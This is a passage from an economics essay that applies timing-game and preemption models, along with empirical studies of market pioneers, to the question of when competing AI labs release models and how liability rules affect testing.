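| Case | First, best and last place pay | Date of rush | Share of players in rush | Payoff compared with all moving at date 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear (θ = 1/4) | 1.08, 1.15, 0.58 | 1.4 | 37.5% | 58% |
| Neither (θ = 1/2), early outcome | 0.83, 1.08, 0.83 | 3.9 | 75% | 83% |
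| Neither, on-time outcome | 0.83, 1.08, 0.83 | 9 | 100% | 100% |
| Neither, late outcome | 0.83, 1.08, 0.83 | 16.8 | 75% | 83% |
| Greed (θ = 3/4) | 0.58, 1.15, 1.08 | 25.3 | 37.5% | 58% |

Greed has the opposite effect to fear. Nobody wants to move first, so players wait until after the product has started to lose value. They then move gradually, until everyone who is left moves at once. Labs might behave like this if latecomers could copy the leader's work cheaply.

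With neither fear nor greed, the rush can come early, on time or late, depending on what players expect each other to do, as in the three-lab example. This is the only case in which everyone can move on the best date.

Stronger fear makes the rush earlier but smaller, so a small cluster of releases could indicate more fear than a large one. Anderson and colleagues also show that, when the value of acting rises and falls in a fairly regular way, the players who remain after an early rush move at a decreasing rate. If greed has delayed everyone, players then move at an increasing rate until the final rush. These patterns could help identify the motive in a market with hundreds of firms, but a few labs don't provide enough releases to tell them apart.

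If last place is bad enough, everyone moves at the start, which Anderson and colleagues call panic. In the example above, the product is worth 1 at the start and 4.07 at its best, so if last place is worth less than about a quarter of the average, moving immediately with everyone else is better than coming last on the best date.

### Would a tie protect everyone?

The three-lab example allows an outcome in which every lab waits, but fear of coming last rules out that outcome. The two approaches differ in how they treat ties and in how much a lab must give up to get ahead.

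In the three-lab example, no lab incurs the penalty if all of them release together, and the only way to get ahead is to release months early, which lowers a lab's payoff by 2. Under fear, someone still gets last place when players move together, and a player can get ahead by moving a moment earlier while losing almost nothing.

Which is closer to frontier AI depends on how customers treat releases that are close together. If they consider launches a week apart to be simultaneous, a lab gains nothing by launching a day earlier, and it is easier for labs to wait together. If each launch draws customers who then don't look at the next one, even a few days could matter. It also depends on how much testing a lab would have to skip. A lab that has finished its tests gives up little by launching a day earlier, but a lab that would have to skip two months of tests gives up much more.

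Hiring shows how people can rush even when going first has an obvious drawback. Park and Smith note that federal judges have hired law students as clerks long before the students finished their second year. Hiring early may make an employer look bad to its colleagues, but the best candidates may be gone if it waits.

Anderson and colleagues model this trade-off in hiring. If the best candidate left for the last employer is half as good as the first employer's choice, employers still fear hiring last unless the stigma of hiring first takes away more than about 43% of what the first employer would otherwise gain. If AI releases worked the same way, public criticism of the first lab to release a poorly tested model would have to take away a large share of what that lab would gain to prevent a rush.

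### What changes when labs can see each other launch?

The theory of fear and greed fits frontier labs imperfectly because it assumes a continuum of players, so many that no single one affects the outcome. That assumption suits a bank run with thousands of depositors better than a market with five or six labs. In the three-lab example, one lab's decision alone lowers the threshold from 0.63 to 0.4.

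The theory also assumes that players choose their dates without reacting to each other. *Caller Number Five and related timing games* argues that this assumption suits decisions made well in advance, such as when to enter a high-tech market or release a film. It may also suit a lab's decision about when to train a model, but a lab can often change its launch date after seeing what a rival does.

When players can see each other's moves, the mathematics is harder, because they can base their plans on how many others are left. An appendix to the same paper considers equilibria in which players rush only when they have to. Under an extra condition on the payoffs, rushes in these equilibria are still at least as large as one would predict from the payoffs alone, and the waits before them are shorter.

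In *Clock Games*, Brunnermeier and Morgan (2006) study a small number of players. In the version they tested, six traders hold an asset whose price rises by 2% each period. At a random time, its true value stops growing, but the price keeps rising. Each trader gets a signal of this at a random time within a fixed window. The first three to sell get the price at the moment they sell, and the other three get only the true value.

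Of the first three sellers in the clock game, the first gets the lowest price and the third does best. The penalty starts with the fourth. Because there is no prize for being first, the game is a good test of whether people will rush only to avoid being late, though the rising price also gives traders a reason to wait.

If sales are hidden, each trader sells a fixed time after getting the signal. Brunnermeier and Morgan's formula gives a wait of about 23 periods when the window is 90 periods, but only about 5 when it is 50. A shorter window makes it easier for traders to guess when their rivals will sell and to sell just before them. This is similar to Hopenhayn and Squintani's result that secrecy can make a race last longer.

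If sales are visible, all the other traders sell as soon as the first one does. Brunnermeier and Morgan (2008), in a later version of *Clock Games*, explain that the first sale makes it common knowledge that the price is above the true value, so every trader knows it and knows that the others do too. Only two good places are left for five traders, so any trader who waits risks not getting one.

Visibility has two opposing effects on how long traders wait before the first sale. It makes waiting more dangerous, because a single sale by anyone is now enough to set off the rush. It also makes being caught less harmful, because each of the five remaining traders has a two-in-five chance of getting one of the two good places. With a window of 90 periods, the first effect is stronger and the wait falls from about 23 periods to 14. With a window shorter than about 60 periods, the second effect is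 stronger and visibility makes traders wait longer.

The number of players also affects how long they wait. Brunnermeier and Morgan find that when moves are visible, nobody waits if there is a continuum of players, but there is some delay if there are only a few. The theory for large crowds may therefore overstate how quickly a small group of labs would start to rush, even if the rush would be just as sudden once one of them moved.

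Brunnermeier and Morgan tested these predictions on 192 people at the University of California, Berkeley. Each person played 45 rounds (35 in one session, which had network problems), with new groups of six in each round. People waited in every version of the game, and they waited longer when the window was longer. When they could see each other's sales, they waited at first and then followed one another in selling.

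People were less consistent than the theory predicts. Some regularly sold earlier than others, and some sold before receiving any signal. Brunnermeier and Morgan also warn that they described the game as asset trading, and that people might behave differently if it were described as a product launch.

The results support the idea that one visible move can set off a rush among people who gain nothing from going first. But in this game, as in the Santa Cruz experiment, latecomers can't move at all. If a lab can follow a rival soon enough to lose less than it would have by rushing, being able to see rivals' launches makes waiting safer, because the lab can keep testing until it knows it has to respond. Otherwise, a rival's launch may be a sign that the last good places are about to be taken.

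## When does competition make AI firms release too soon, and when does it make them wait?

When a rival releases first, a lab that is still testing loses customers, which is a reason to hurry. But the release may also show whether a similar system is safe and whether people will pay for it, which is a reason to wait. Standard preemption models leave out this second effect. Choi and colleagues include both, and they find that competition can make firms release earlier or later than would maximize their joint profit.

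### Two firms that don't know if their systems are safe

As in the earlier example of two firms with possibly unsafe systems, each firm releases at once or tests for one period first, keeps its test result private and withdraws a system that proves unsafe. All amounts are multiples of what a safe system earns in one period when it has the market to itself. Six numbers describe the situation:

- λ is the chance that a firm's system is unsafe.
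- L is the firm's liability, the amount it pays if it serves the whole market with an unsafe system.
- β is the chance that a test catches a fault.
- ρ measures how closely the firms' risks are linked, from 0 (independent) to 1 (both systems are safe or both are unsafe).
- k is the share of the second-period market that a firm keeps if it alone released early, its system is safe and its rival then joins. It is more than one half.
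- δ is the weight of the second period relative to the first.

Releasing a system reveals by the end of the period whether it is safe. When both firms are in the market, they split the revenue equally if the system is safe and the damages equally if it is unsafe.

The chance that both systems are safe is (1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ). With λ at 20% and ρ at 0.5, that is 72%. Both are unsafe 12% of the time, and exactly one is unsafe 16% of the time.

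### When tests catch every fault

Suppose first that β is 1, so a firm that waits one period knows for certain whether its system is safe. Two quantities then decide what happens:

E_s = (1 − λ) − λL

E_p = δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(k − ½)

E_s is the average result of one period on the market with an untested system. Choi and colleagues assume it is negative, because otherwise the firms would jointly want to release immediately. E_p is the value of the early firm's extra market share. It depends on the chance that both systems are safe, because the firms end up sharing the market only in that case.

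The preemption incentive (the gain from releasing early when the rival waits) is E_s + E_p. The fear-of-missing-out incentive (the gain when the rival releases early too) is ½E_s + E_p, which is larger because two firms that release together split the first-period loss. There are three possible results:

- If E_p is larger than the loss E_s, each firm does better by releasing early whatever its rival does.
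- If E_p is between half of that loss and all of it, both releasing early and both waiting are equilibria.
- If E_p is less than half of that loss, both firms wait.

The firms' joint profit is highest in every case if both wait.

For example, let λ = 0.2, L = 4.5, ρ = 0.5, δ = 1 and k = 0.6. E_s is 0.8 − 0.9, or −0.1, and E_p is 0.72 × 0.1, or 0.072. A firm's payoffs are:

| | Rival releases early | Rival waits |
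|---|---|---|
| Firm releases early | 0.390 | 0.412 |
| Firm waits | 0.368 | 0.440 |

If both firms wait, each gets 0.44, the best result for the pair. But if one releases early, the other gets 0.39 by doing the same and 0.368 by waiting. A firm therefore does better by releasing early if it thinks its rival is more than 56% likely to do so. A 60 to 40 split of the later market is enough to make both firms release early because each expects the other to.

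Small changes in the split change the outcome:

| Share kept by a lone early firm | Preemption incentive | Fear-of-missing-out incentive | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | −0.064 | −0.014 | Both wait |
| 60% | −0.028 | 0.022 | Both release early or both wait |
| 70% | 0.044 | 0.094 | Both release early |

The switches come at about 57% and 64%. At 70%, the firms still get only 0.39 each, less than the 0.44 each would get if both waited. Trust doesn't help them, because a firm that was sure its rival would wait could get 0.484 by releasing early.

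How long the advantage lasts matters as much as its size. If the second period counted twice as much, a 60 to 40 split would have the same effect on E_p as a 70 to 30 split does here, and early release would be dominant. A lab that spends three months on tests has much more to lose if it would then keep its customers for years than if its model will be out of date three months later. Frequent new models should weaken the pressure to release early, unless customers tend to stay with the same lab for its next model.

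The pressure is also stronger when the firms' technologies are more similar, because a firm with a safe system is then more likely to face a rival that also has one. The effect is modest in this example, with E_p rising from 0.064 to 0.080 as ρ goes from 0 to 1.

Competition changes the outcome only in a narrow range of risks, though. With the 60 to 40 split, that range is a chance of a fault between about 18% and 21%. Below it, the firms would jointly want to release at once, and above it, both would wait. With a 75 to 25 split, the upper limit is about 24%. The model shows how a modest advantage could cause a rush, but it doesn't show that rushes are common.

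The self-fulfilling rush also depends on the assumption that the firms split the damages. This assumption is reasonable for harm that grows with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, but less so for an attack that needs only one copy of a model. If each firm had to pay the full 4.5 for its own unsafe system, however few customers it had, each would lose 0.06 by releasing together, and both would wait.

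### Letting a rival find the faults

Real tests miss faults, so a firm that has tested its own system can still learn from what happens to its rival's. Suppose tests catch 80% of faults, with λ at 20% and ρ at 0.5 as before. A clean test lowers a firm's risk from 20% to about 5%. If its rival's system has proved safe, the risk falls further, to about 2%. If the rival's system has failed, the risk is 23%, above the original 20%. With L at 4.5, a firm breaks even at a risk of 18%, so after a rival's failure it would stay out of the market despite its clean result.

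This information is free to the firm that waits, while its rival bears the risk of getting it. Let the two systems be either both safe or both unsafe (ρ = 1), and raise λ to 0.24:

| | Rival releases early | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm releases early | 0.220 | 0.136 |
| Firm waits | 0.304 | 0.186 |

Each firm now does better by waiting, whatever its rival does. So both wait and get 0.186 each, although each would get 0.22 if both released. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry.

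Whether competition makes firms release too early or too late depends on the tests. The next table shows which probabilities of a fault lead to each outcome, with ρ still at 1 and the split still 60 to 40.

| First-period outcome | Tests catch 80% of faults | Tests catch 95% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Both release, the best joint result | Below 21.1% | Below 19.8% |
| Both release, or may do so, although waiting would pay them more | Never | 19.8% to 21.1% |
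| One releases and the other waits, at no joint loss | 21.1% to 23.0% | Never |
| Both wait, although releasing would pay them more | 23.0% to 25.8% | Never |
| Both wait, the best joint result | Above 25.8% | Above 21.1% |

When tests are good, firms learn little from a release that they couldn't have learned privately, so they have little joint reason to release early and only rivalry can push them to do it. When tests are weaker, a release is the best way to find out whether the systems are safe. The firms then jointly want someone to release, but each would prefer the other to go first. The switch between these cases comes when tests catch about 91% of faults. With a 75 to 25 split, it comes at about 82%, because losing the lead is then worse for a firm.

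Better tests can therefore make firms rush in a market where they would otherwise wait too long. Such tests also reduce the number of faulty systems that reach the public, so this isn't an argument against them.

Choi and colleagues find a similar pattern when the risks are only partly linked. They set L to 1, so that releasing an unsafe system loses a firm as much as a safe one earns. As the chance of a fault rises, the market moves from one where firms can race to one where they can wait too long. Above about 73%, both firms wait and are right to. A larger share for the early firm moves the market towards racing, but only if the chance of a fault is below two thirds.

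Firms can even wait too long when their risks are unrelated and they have nothing to learn from each other. If a rival's system is more likely than not to fail, a firm that waits has a good chance of getting the market to itself after the rival withdraws. Waiting too long happens most easily when an early release brings no lasting advantage.

"Too long" here means longer than is best for the firms' profits. Choi and colleagues find that society does best if neither firm releases early when an unsafe release would greatly harm outsiders and the two periods count about equally. In that case, a firm that waits to learn from its rival may protect the public without intending to.

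Qi's model contains no such learning, so a rival's only strategic effect is to bring releases forward. Whether this is a serious omission for frontier AI depends on what labs can learn from one another. A lab can learn from a rival's launch if their models share faults and those faults show up before the lab has to decide on its own release.

A lab also can't learn much from a model that its rival keeps for internal use. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms whose internal capabilities become visible only after a lag. In this model, a longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, and increases what it gains by breaking an agreement to slow down. Waiting to see what a rival releases is riskier if the rival already has a better model it hasn't released.

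### First a race, then a standoff

The pressure to hurry and the temptation to wait can also dominate at different times. *Pioneer, Early Follower or Late Entrant* (Chen, Ishida and Mukherjee, 2022) models two firms that don't know whether a new market is good. Each investigates privately. If the market is bad, a firm may find proof of this at any time, so the longer it goes without finding any, the more confident it becomes that the market is good. Each firm can see when the other enters, but not how much it earns.

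One of their numerical examples, with time measured here in years, shows how this works. The market has a 30% chance of being good. If it is bad, each firm discovers this at a rate of 10% a year. Entry costs 3. A good market pays 1 a year to a firm that is alone in it, or 0.5 a year to each of two firms, and a bad market pays nothing. The interest rate is 10% a year.

A firm that expects to share the market should enter once it is 75% sure that the market is good. On its own research, with no bad news, it would reach that point after 19.5 years. But if its rival enters, it learns that the rival has found no bad news either. This makes its evidence twice as strong, and it needs less further research:

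| First firm enters in year | Second firm follows in year | Years alone for the first firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 14.5 | 9.5 |
| 8 | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| 9.7 or later | Immediately | 0 |

(The second firm follows only if it has still found no bad news.)

An early entrant hasn't had time to learn much, so its entry reveals little to its rival, and it has the market to itself for years. Each firm therefore wants to enter first. After year 9.7, entry is so convincing that the rival follows immediately. The first firm then takes the risk of being wrong and gets no time alone in the market, so each firm would rather go second.

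A pause comes between the race and the standoff. During it, the first firm to enter would have the market to itself too briefly to gain from going first, and neither firm is yet confident enough to enter a market it would have to share. If neither has entered when the pause starts, neither will enter before about year 19.

The race to enter early may never start. In the example above, a firm sure of being first would enter after about 4.6 years, and competition makes the firms start entering sooner. If two firms in a good market earned 0.6 each instead of 0.5, with a lone firm still earning 1, entering early wouldn't be worth it, and nobody would enter for at least 15 years.

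Chen and colleagues find that firms that enter during the race do so too early to maximize their joint profit. The pioneer ignores that its rival would learn more from a later entry, and the second firm ignores the customers it takes from the first. During the standoff, the first firm enters too late if the firms were initially doubtful enough about the market.

In this situation, the first entry was too early if the two are far apart, and the firms had waited too long if they are close together. If this applied to frontier labs, a cluster of launches would be evidence that they had hesitated earlier, not that they were racing. But preemption and coincidence also produce clusters, so we can't tell from timing alone which explanation is right.

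I would expect the standoff to fit some AI releases better than others.

A lab has more reason to let a rival release first when it knows little about the demand for a product or the lawsuits that could follow. This may be the case for an AI system that manages customers' money, for example, whereas labs already know that people will pay for a general chatbot.

Chen and colleagues also argue that a lasting advantage for the pioneer can help, because if customers are slow to switch, more firms will be willing to go first and everyone learns sooner. Choi and colleagues instead recommend reducing first-mover advantages. Both can be right, since a larger advantage helps if firms are waiting too long but hurts if they are racing. Chen and colleagues' argument also leaves out harm to outsiders, and that harm makes early experiments less attractive to society.

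### What liability can correct

A firm that pays for only part of the harm it causes, and earns only part of the benefit, may choose a bad release date even without a rival. Let C be what users gain from a safe system for each 1 that the firm earns, and let D be the total harm from an unsafe one. Choi and colleagues show that a lone firm makes the choice that is best for society if its liability is

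L = D/(1 + C).

This is because society compares a harm of D with a benefit of 1 + C, while the firm compares a payment of L with earnings of 1. The rule makes the two ratios equal. If users gain as much as the firm earns and an unsafe system does 9 of harm, the firm should pay 4.5. Paying all 9 would be too much, because the firm would bear all of the harm but receive only half of the benefit. It would then break even on an untested release at a 10% risk that the system is unsafe, whereas society breaks even at 18%.

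The rule doesn't stop a race. In the worked case with perfect tests, liability is 4.5, which is the right level if C is 1 and D is 9. Society then gets 1.76 if both firms wait and 1.56 if both release early, yet both may still release early. The rule aligns the firms' joint profit with society's interests, but each firm cares only about its own share of that profit. Qi reaches a similar conclusion about a tax equal to the harm from releasing slightly too soon, which corrects for the harm to others but doesn't remove the motive to beat a rival.

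A higher liability charge could stop the race in this example. A charge above about 4.7 removes the early-release equilibrium when the split is 60 to 40, and a charge above about 5.4 removes it when the split is 70 to 30. When tests are perfect, the extra charge does no harm because firms that wait never release an unsafe system, but when tests are imperfect, a charge that is too high can keep useful systems off the market.

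Liability also deters a firm only if the firm believes its own system is risky enough. With a liability of 4.5, a lab that puts the risk at 20% expects to lose 0.1 from a period on the market with an untested system, while a lab that puts it at 10% expects to gain 0.45 and so isn't deterred. Choi and colleagues cite work by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, who find that taxes on harm fall short because regulators can't observe what developers believe. They propose separate rules for testing and for public release.

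*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* examines systems that attackers and defenders can both use. It finds that stronger liability increases spending on defence, but attackers who expect the repairs rush to strike before they are made, so partial liability can be best. If attackers go without access for longer, the best level of liability stays the same or rises, so the paper recommends choosing the liability and the release date together.

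### How much depends on the assumptions

With more than two firms, the penalty for being last can by itself cause a rush, but each firm can also more easily wait for another to experiment first, so the overall effect of adding firms is unclear. The effect of a larger market isn't obvious either. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds a critical market size above which firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off.

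Releasing a system is a fairly low-risk experiment if the firm can undo a bad release, as assumed so far. If an unsafe system instead stayed in use and the firm kept paying for the damage, both firms would wait in the worked case with perfect tests. Each would get −0.1 if both released early, while a firm that waited for its test would get 0.32 even if its rival had released early. This matters for labs that publish their models' weights, because they can't recall the copies. But permanent harm deters a firm only to the extent that the firm pays for it. The calculation also changes if a disaster would ruin the firm's competitors, as in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

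The fear of being last depends most on the assumption that k measures both what the early firm gains and what the late firm loses. If the early firm has 60% of the market, the late firm must have 40%. In reality, some of the late firm's customers might give up on AI products or go to a third supplier, and the early firm might attract people who would otherwise have bought nothing.

The early and late firms' shares are easy to separate because each share affects only that firm's own payoff. The table separates them for the worked case with perfect tests, where each firm's payoff is still 0.39 if both release and 0.44 if both wait.

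| Early firm's share | Late firm's share | Payoff to a lone early firm | Payoff to its late rival | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.412 | 0.368 | Both release early or both wait |
| 50% | 40% | 0.340 | 0.368 | Both release early or both wait |
| 70% | 50% | 0.484 | 0.440 | One releases early and the other waits |

(A share of 50% is what each firm would have if they had released together. The shares in the last row add up to more than 100% because the early firm has enlarged the market.)

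In the middle row, releasing early gains a firm no market share, and a firm that does so alone earns less than its late rival. Both firms may still release early, because each would be worse off waiting if the other released. In the last row, going first is valuable and going second carries no penalty, so only one firm releases early.

Without a first-mover advantage, however, a firm needs to be more confident that its rival will release early before it should do so too. In the top row, it should release early if it thinks the chance of its rival doing so is above 56%. In the middle row, the threshold is 82%, because a firm that releases early while its rival waits loses the benefit of testing and gains nothing.

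## Are the firms that enter first the best placed?

The firms in the models so far have mostly been identical, so chance decides which one leads. Real labs differ in research, computing power, money and customers. If the best-placed lab always released first, the others would be reacting to the firm most able to test and support its product. But the first lab to release could instead be one that has little to lose or underestimates the risks.

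### Two unequal firms

*Regulation and Preemptive Technology Adoption* (Riordan, 1992) studies two rivals deciding when to adopt a technology that gets cheaper over time. *Inefficient Entry Order in Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2012) explains that this analysis implies the firm that would earn more after entering goes first.

The earlier two-firm example shows why if one firm is made stronger. The stronger firm now earns 12 a year alone and 5 when both share the market, while the weak firm still earns 10 and 4. Entry costs are unchanged.

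The weak firm would rather lead than follow from year 6.6. The strong firm would rather lead from year 4.9, because it earns more in each year it is alone in the market and would have more of those years before its rival followed. It can therefore enter just before the weak firm would, and it has no reason to enter earlier because its own best date is year 8.0. So the strong firm enters at year 6.6 and the weak firm follows at year 13.5.

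When the two firms were equal, the first entered at 6.1 and earned no more than the second. Here the strong firm earns 16.4 and the weak one 6.9. If the weak firm were weaker still, it would never want to lead, and the strong firm could wait until 8.0. Inequality slows the race. It also means a pioneer can earn more than a later entrant partly because it was stronger to begin with.

Regulation can change which firm enters first. Riordan finds that price and entry rules often slow adoption by making preemption less attractive, and that they sometimes discourage one firm so much that its rival adopts first. Rules that burdened one AI lab more than another could similarly lead the other to deploy first.

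*Preemptive Adoptions of an Emerging Technology* (Riordan and Salant, 1994) models firms that can repeatedly adopt a technology as it improves. If the firms compete on price, the same firm makes every adoption, and the race uses up all of its profit. Frontier AI doesn't fit this pattern, since the lead changes hands often. The result also may not hold when firms compete on quantity.

### When the strong firm would rather be second

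Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler show that adding a third firm can reverse the order of entry. In their model, one strong firm faces two weak ones, and a weak firm can enter first, followed by the strong firm and then the other weak firm. The invented profits below produce this outcome with the same entry costs as before.

| Yearly profit | Alone | With one rival | With two rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
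| Strong firm | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Each weak firm | 10 | 5 (5.2 if the rival is also weak) | 1 |

If the strong firm enters first, the two weak firms then compete for second place. Coming third is so bad for them that one enters as early as year 8.6.

If a weak firm enters first, the other weak firm won't compete to enter second, because the strong firm would follow it by year 13.5 and cut its profit to 1 a year. The strong firm can therefore wait until year 11.5, the best entry date for a firm earning 6 a year.

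A firm that enters in year 6 would thus have the market to itself for 2.6 years if it is strong and 5.5 years if it is weak. The strong firm could get at most 7.8 by entering first and having some time alone, but it gets 10.1 by entering second. So it waits, and the two weak firms compete to enter first until one does at year 6.0. The strong firm would enter first only if it earned more than about 16 a year while alone in the market.

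This reversal has limits. If all three firms differ, the weakest can't be first, because the middle one would gain more from leading and would enter before it. In Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's numerical examples, the reversal requires the weak firms' production costs to be at most about 16% above the strong firm's, and the range is often much narrower. It doesn't occur in any of the examples where the cost of entry falls by only 2% a year. Where it does occur, customers buy from a less efficient firm and wait longer for a second one, and these losses tend to outweigh the savings on entry costs.

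A leading lab might hesitate for this reason if its launch would make smaller labs rush to be second. But the example depends on a strong firm saving a lot by waiting for years, and a lab with a finished model would not save that much.

### An incumbent has existing profits to lose

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer would, because the new profits partly replace profits the monopolist already earns. Economists call this the replacement effect.

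For example, suppose an incumbent earns 8 a year from an old product, and a new product would earn 10 a year for whichever firm sold it alone. Launching it would raise the incumbent's earnings by 2 a year and a newcomer's by 10. With the entry costs used above and no threat from rivals, the incumbent would launch in year 17.0 and the newcomer in year 9.0. The incumbent may therefore launch later even if it has better engineers and more customers.

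However, this assumes that the incumbent will keep its old profits if it does nothing. Suppose it learns that the newcomer is about to launch, after which the incumbent would earn 3 a year and the newcomer 4. If launching first would keep the newcomer out, the incumbent would earn 10 a year instead of 3, a gain of 7 compared with the newcomer's 4. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made a similar argument about patents in 1982. So the replacement effect slows down an incumbent that feels safe, but the incumbent can have a strong reason to hurry once a rival appears.

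*First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012), a review of research on early entry, also lists fear of losing existing sales among the reasons established firms respond slowly to new products. It cites a study of 45 office products and consumer durables, in which pioneers that already sold the previous generation of a product survived for less time than those that didn't.

### The most optimistic firm moves first

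*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) describes another reason why the wrong firm may lead. It considers a group of people who can each take an action that affects everyone, and who each judge separately whether it would do more good than harm. Even if their judgements are right on average, the action happens as soon as one person is too optimistic.

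Suppose five labs have similar systems that are unsafe, and each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly judging its system safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance that at least one gets it wrong is 67%. With two labs it would be 36%, and with ten it would be 89%. Adding labs therefore raises the danger even if all of them are equally careful.

The labs' judgements are probably not fully independent, because they use similar tests and read the same research. Suppose that half the time they all rely on the same evidence and reach the same conclusion, and half the time they judge independently. The chance that at least one lab makes a mistake falls to 44%. If they always agreed, it would be 20%, the same as for a single lab. But correlation also makes it more likely that every lab misses the fault. That chance is about 10% in the half-and-half case, compared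 with 0.03% when all the judgements are independent.

A lab can partly correct for the curse by considering its rivals' judgements. Suppose there is a 30% chance that all the systems are unsafe, and that a lab wrongly rejects a safe system 10% of the time. If the lab's own tests are favourable, the risk falls to about 9%. If it then learns that one rival independently reached the opposite conclusion, the risk rises to 43%. A rival's silence is weaker evidence of danger, since the rival may just not have finished its model.

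Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should give weight to what the group would decide. If the five labs released only when at least three judged the systems safe, the chance of releasing an unsafe system would fall from 67% to about 6%, again assuming independent judgements.

The curse can arise without competition, because even among labs that don't mind being beaten, one will sometimes be too optimistic and release an unsafe system. Competition makes the mistake spread, since one early release can prompt the others, as in the three-lab example. The first lab to release isn't always mistaken, though. It may have tested more thoroughly than its rivals or built a safer system.

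Optimism about demand can have a similar effect. If the firm that most overestimates a new market tends to enter it first, many pioneers should fail.

### Were pioneers stronger to begin with?

Robinson, Fornell and Sullivan (1992), in *Are Market Pioneers Intrinsically Stronger Than Later Entrants*, used 171 entries by existing companies into new lines of business to test two explanations for pioneers' success. The first is that firms with better skills and more resources choose to pioneer because it is attractive. The second is that markets require different skills as they develop, so pioneers and later entrants are good at different things. The results tended to support the second explanation, with pioneers having different skills from later entrants but not better ones.

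*First-Mover Advantages from Pioneering New Markets* (Robinson, Kalyanaram and Urban, 1994), a survey of the evidence, reports that half of first entrants spent more than 50% of their sales on research and development in their first two years, compared with 11% of early followers and 9% of late entrants. Lieberman and Montgomery's original review of first-mover advantages, published in 1988, had suggested that firms with excellent research would find it attractive to go first, while firms better at manufacturing and marketing might not.

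This fits frontier labs reasonably well. A lab with strong research but few customers has reason to launch early, while a company with a large sales force and popular products can enter later. But the 171 entrants were all established companies diversifying, so the study doesn't compare them with start-ups.

A firm's strength and its early entry can also reinforce each other. In their later review, Lieberman and Montgomery describe how Samsung led several generations of memory chips. It earned high profits at the start of each generation, when it faced little price competition, and spent them on developing the next one. This makes it hard to tell how much of Samsung's success came from entering first.

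Franco and colleagues (2009), in *Moderating Effects of Technological Capabilities on Market Pioneering–Firm Survival Relationship*, argue that studies of pioneering need to account for firms' other capabilities, because these may be what makes pioneers succeed. Kalyanaram and Urban did this for consumer goods by treating the order of entry as something firms choose according to their skills and resources, and the estimated penalty for entering late went up. So pioneers' success isn't necessarily due to their other capabilities.

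### Counting the pioneers that failed

Much of the evidence that pioneers do well comes from PIMS, a database in which managers report on their own business units. Among 371 mature consumer-goods businesses, those that called themselves pioneers averaged a 29% market share, compared with 17% for early followers and 12% for late entrants. Pioneers in industrial goods also averaged 29%.

These figures have survivor bias because they leave out businesses that had already closed. If ten firms each pioneer a different market and five go bankrupt, the remaining five may have an average market share of 30% in a later survey. The average for all ten would be 15%, because the failed firms have no share.

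Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, tried to avoid this by using old magazines and books to find the first firm to sell each product. Their main results cover 36 product categories, including video recorders, chewing gum and personal computers. They compared these pioneers with early leaders, the firms with the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
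|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still the market leader | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, though the gap was five years in categories that began after the Second World War. Pioneers that survived had an average market share of 19%, but the average for all pioneers, including those that failed, was roughly half that.

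Golder and Tellis also found that successful later entrants can be misremembered as pioneers. More than half of the businesses in PIMS called themselves pioneers, sometimes including several competitors in the same market. MITS sold personal computers before Apple did, though many people think of Apple as the pioneer.

Robinson, Kalyanaram and Urban object to some of the firms that Golder and Tellis count as pioneers. In light beer, for example, Golder and Tellis list Trommer's Red Letter, which a small Brooklyn brewer sold for about six weeks in 1961. Miller Lite, the leader, came out nationally in 1975. The number of pioneers that still lead rises from four to 12 out of 36 if a firm must reach a competitive scale to count as an entrant and if plain-paper copiers are a different market from coated-paper ones. Lieberman and Montgomery likewise consider Xerox a pioneer, while Golder and Tellis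 treat it as a late entrant.

Leaving out firms that failed to reach a competitive scale is partly justified, because a brewer that sold a beer for six weeks never had much chance to benefit from being first. But it also brings back some of the survivor bias, and Golder and Tellis warn that if markets are defined narrowly enough, every leader becomes the pioneer of its own niche. The early failures matter to a firm deciding whether to go first, because it might become one of them.

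The comparison with early leaders also exaggerates the advantage of entering later. Early leaders had by definition already beaten their rivals, while the pioneers include firms that failed. A fair test would compare the pioneers with all later entrants, including those that failed. Golder and Tellis looked at about 500 brands in 50 categories, or about ten per category, and ten brands can't have an average share above 10%. The pioneers' 10% may therefore be about average, or better than average if the study missed some brands.

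Evidence on survival is similarly mixed. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a review that found no relation between order of entry and long-term survival, but also studies of foreign firms entering China that found advantages in entering early. They also note that some pioneers hope to be bought by a larger company, so the end of a brand isn't always a failure.

Whether entering first helps a firm seems to depend a lot on how fast the product improves. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* (2002) examines 36 product categories and finds that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where later entrants could use much better technology. They also did worse where customers cared more about quality than variety. AI models improve quickly and customers care about their quality, so an old product such as chewing gum is probably a poor guide to what a lab gains by being first.

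### Do pioneers earn more?

A large market share can be expensive to win. Robinson, Kalyanaram and Urban report figures collected by Mary Lambkin on 129 new businesses and 187 slightly older ones:

| Average return on sales | First four years | Years five to eight |
|---|---|---|
| Pioneers | −40% | 11% |
| Early followers | −13% | 6% |
| Late entrants | −16% | 4% |

Pioneers lost much more at first and earned more later. But the two columns cover different businesses, and the second includes only those that survived their early losses.

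*Sustainable Pioneering Advantage* (Boulding and Christen, 2003) finds that pioneers have a sales advantage but a larger cost disadvantage, so on average they are less profitable than later entrants. They earn more for the first 12 to 14 years and less after that. Patents, a strong market position and customers who learn little about competing products can together make the advantage last.

The two studies disagree about the early years, perhaps because Lambkin's figures are simple averages. Boulding and Christen adjust for firms choosing when to enter, and find strong support for this adjustment. Their data also come from PIMS, which leaves out failed pioneers and failed later entrants, so the direction of any remaining bias depends on which group fails more often.

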